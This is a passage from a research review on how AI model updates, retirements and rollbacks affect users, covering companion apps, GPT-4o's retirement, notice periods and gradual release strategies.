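The simplest way to restore choice is to let people return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by again asking users of companion apps, 320 in this case, to imagine an update. Half read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and half read that it behaved as before. Some in each group also read that they could return to the original companion. All participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion on a 100-point scale.

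| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back helped people whose companion had changed for the worse, but they still expected to mourn much more than people whose companion had stayed the same. It slightly upset people whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suggest that the offer made them wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see. A provider that offers this option may therefore need to say clearly what has changed, even if users won't notice any difference.

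Both Replika and OpenAI restored what they had removed, but neither case clearly shows whether this helped users. The Replika posts end in February 2023, before the company restored the old version. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026, six months after the model had come back. The extra time didn't satisfy everyone, but it may have helped many others, who moved to a newer model during those months and had no reason to protest.

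Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend keeping established models available during a transition where possible. This would let people finish urgent work with the old version while they learn where the new one fails, and compare the two on their own tasks. However, participants in Solomon and colleagues' experiment accepted most harmful updates when they compared versions on an uninformative example, so having both versions doesn't guarantee that people will choose the better one.

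Old versions can also have faults that a provider has good reason to remove. In Keeman and Keeman's scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis when the child first hinted at it, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Users who want a familiar companion may be most exposed to this weakness. This is a reason to limit how long, or for what purposes, an old version stays available, but it doesn't justify removing it overnight from people who use it to edit text.

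To rely on a version, people also need it to stay fixed. OpenAI let developers use the latest GPT-4o from ChatGPT under a name that always pointed to the newest release, but removed this option in February 2026. According to Wu, the most recent fixed copy available in August 2026 dated from November 2024, so developers who preferred a later version had no exact copy to return to.

Some of an old version's behaviour may survive after that version is gone. OpenAI said it had used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth in designing newer models, but four people with AI companions still noticed a difference, Semafor reported in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*. Users also try to recreate the old behaviour themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who responded to disruptive updates by giving their companion new instructions or moving it to another platform.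 This leaves users to do the adapting, and nobody seems to have measured how well their efforts work.

### Notice and gradual release

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That may be enough for someone who uses the model to draft emails, but Tursio's first migration of prompts took much longer. No study has compared shorter and longer notice periods for an AI assistant, and the research described earlier did not test how change notices affect performance.

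Wu cites research on ordinary software services that programs use to exchange data. It recommends marking an old service as outdated before removing it and telling developers what to use instead. This works best if the replacement does the same job in a predictable way. A new language model rarely does, so a notice that only names the successor would leave users to discover the differences themselves.

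Companion apps also raise the question of how to end a relationship that matters to the user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that no platform had introduced deliberate endings. A forum summary, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists the paper's recommendations, which include advance notice, a gradual "sunset" period and a readable copy of past chats. These ideas are sensible, but they come mainly from an analysis of English-language Reddit posts, not from a comparison of different endings.

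In a gradual release, users could choose when to switch, or the provider could move them over in groups. Lai cites studies of other software in which people adapted better if they could opt in and had clear settings. Moving people in groups gives them no such control. It can also make a problem harder to recognise, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

The workplace study suggests a third approach, which is to introduce an agent's abilities one at a time. One team treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct. Another participant wanted it to show it could handle direct requests before it acted on its own initiative. Qadri and colleagues recommend designing agents this way, but all the teams had the same highly active agent, so the study didn't test whether a slower start would earn more trust.

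A provider that moves users to an update in groups could study its effects by choosing at random who gets it first. It could then compare their work with that of similar users who still have the old version. It could count how often each group finished a task, accepted a wrong answer or had to repeat a request, including among users who never complain, and track how long any difference lasted. It could also give half of each group a specific notice about what had changed and see whether they adapted faster.
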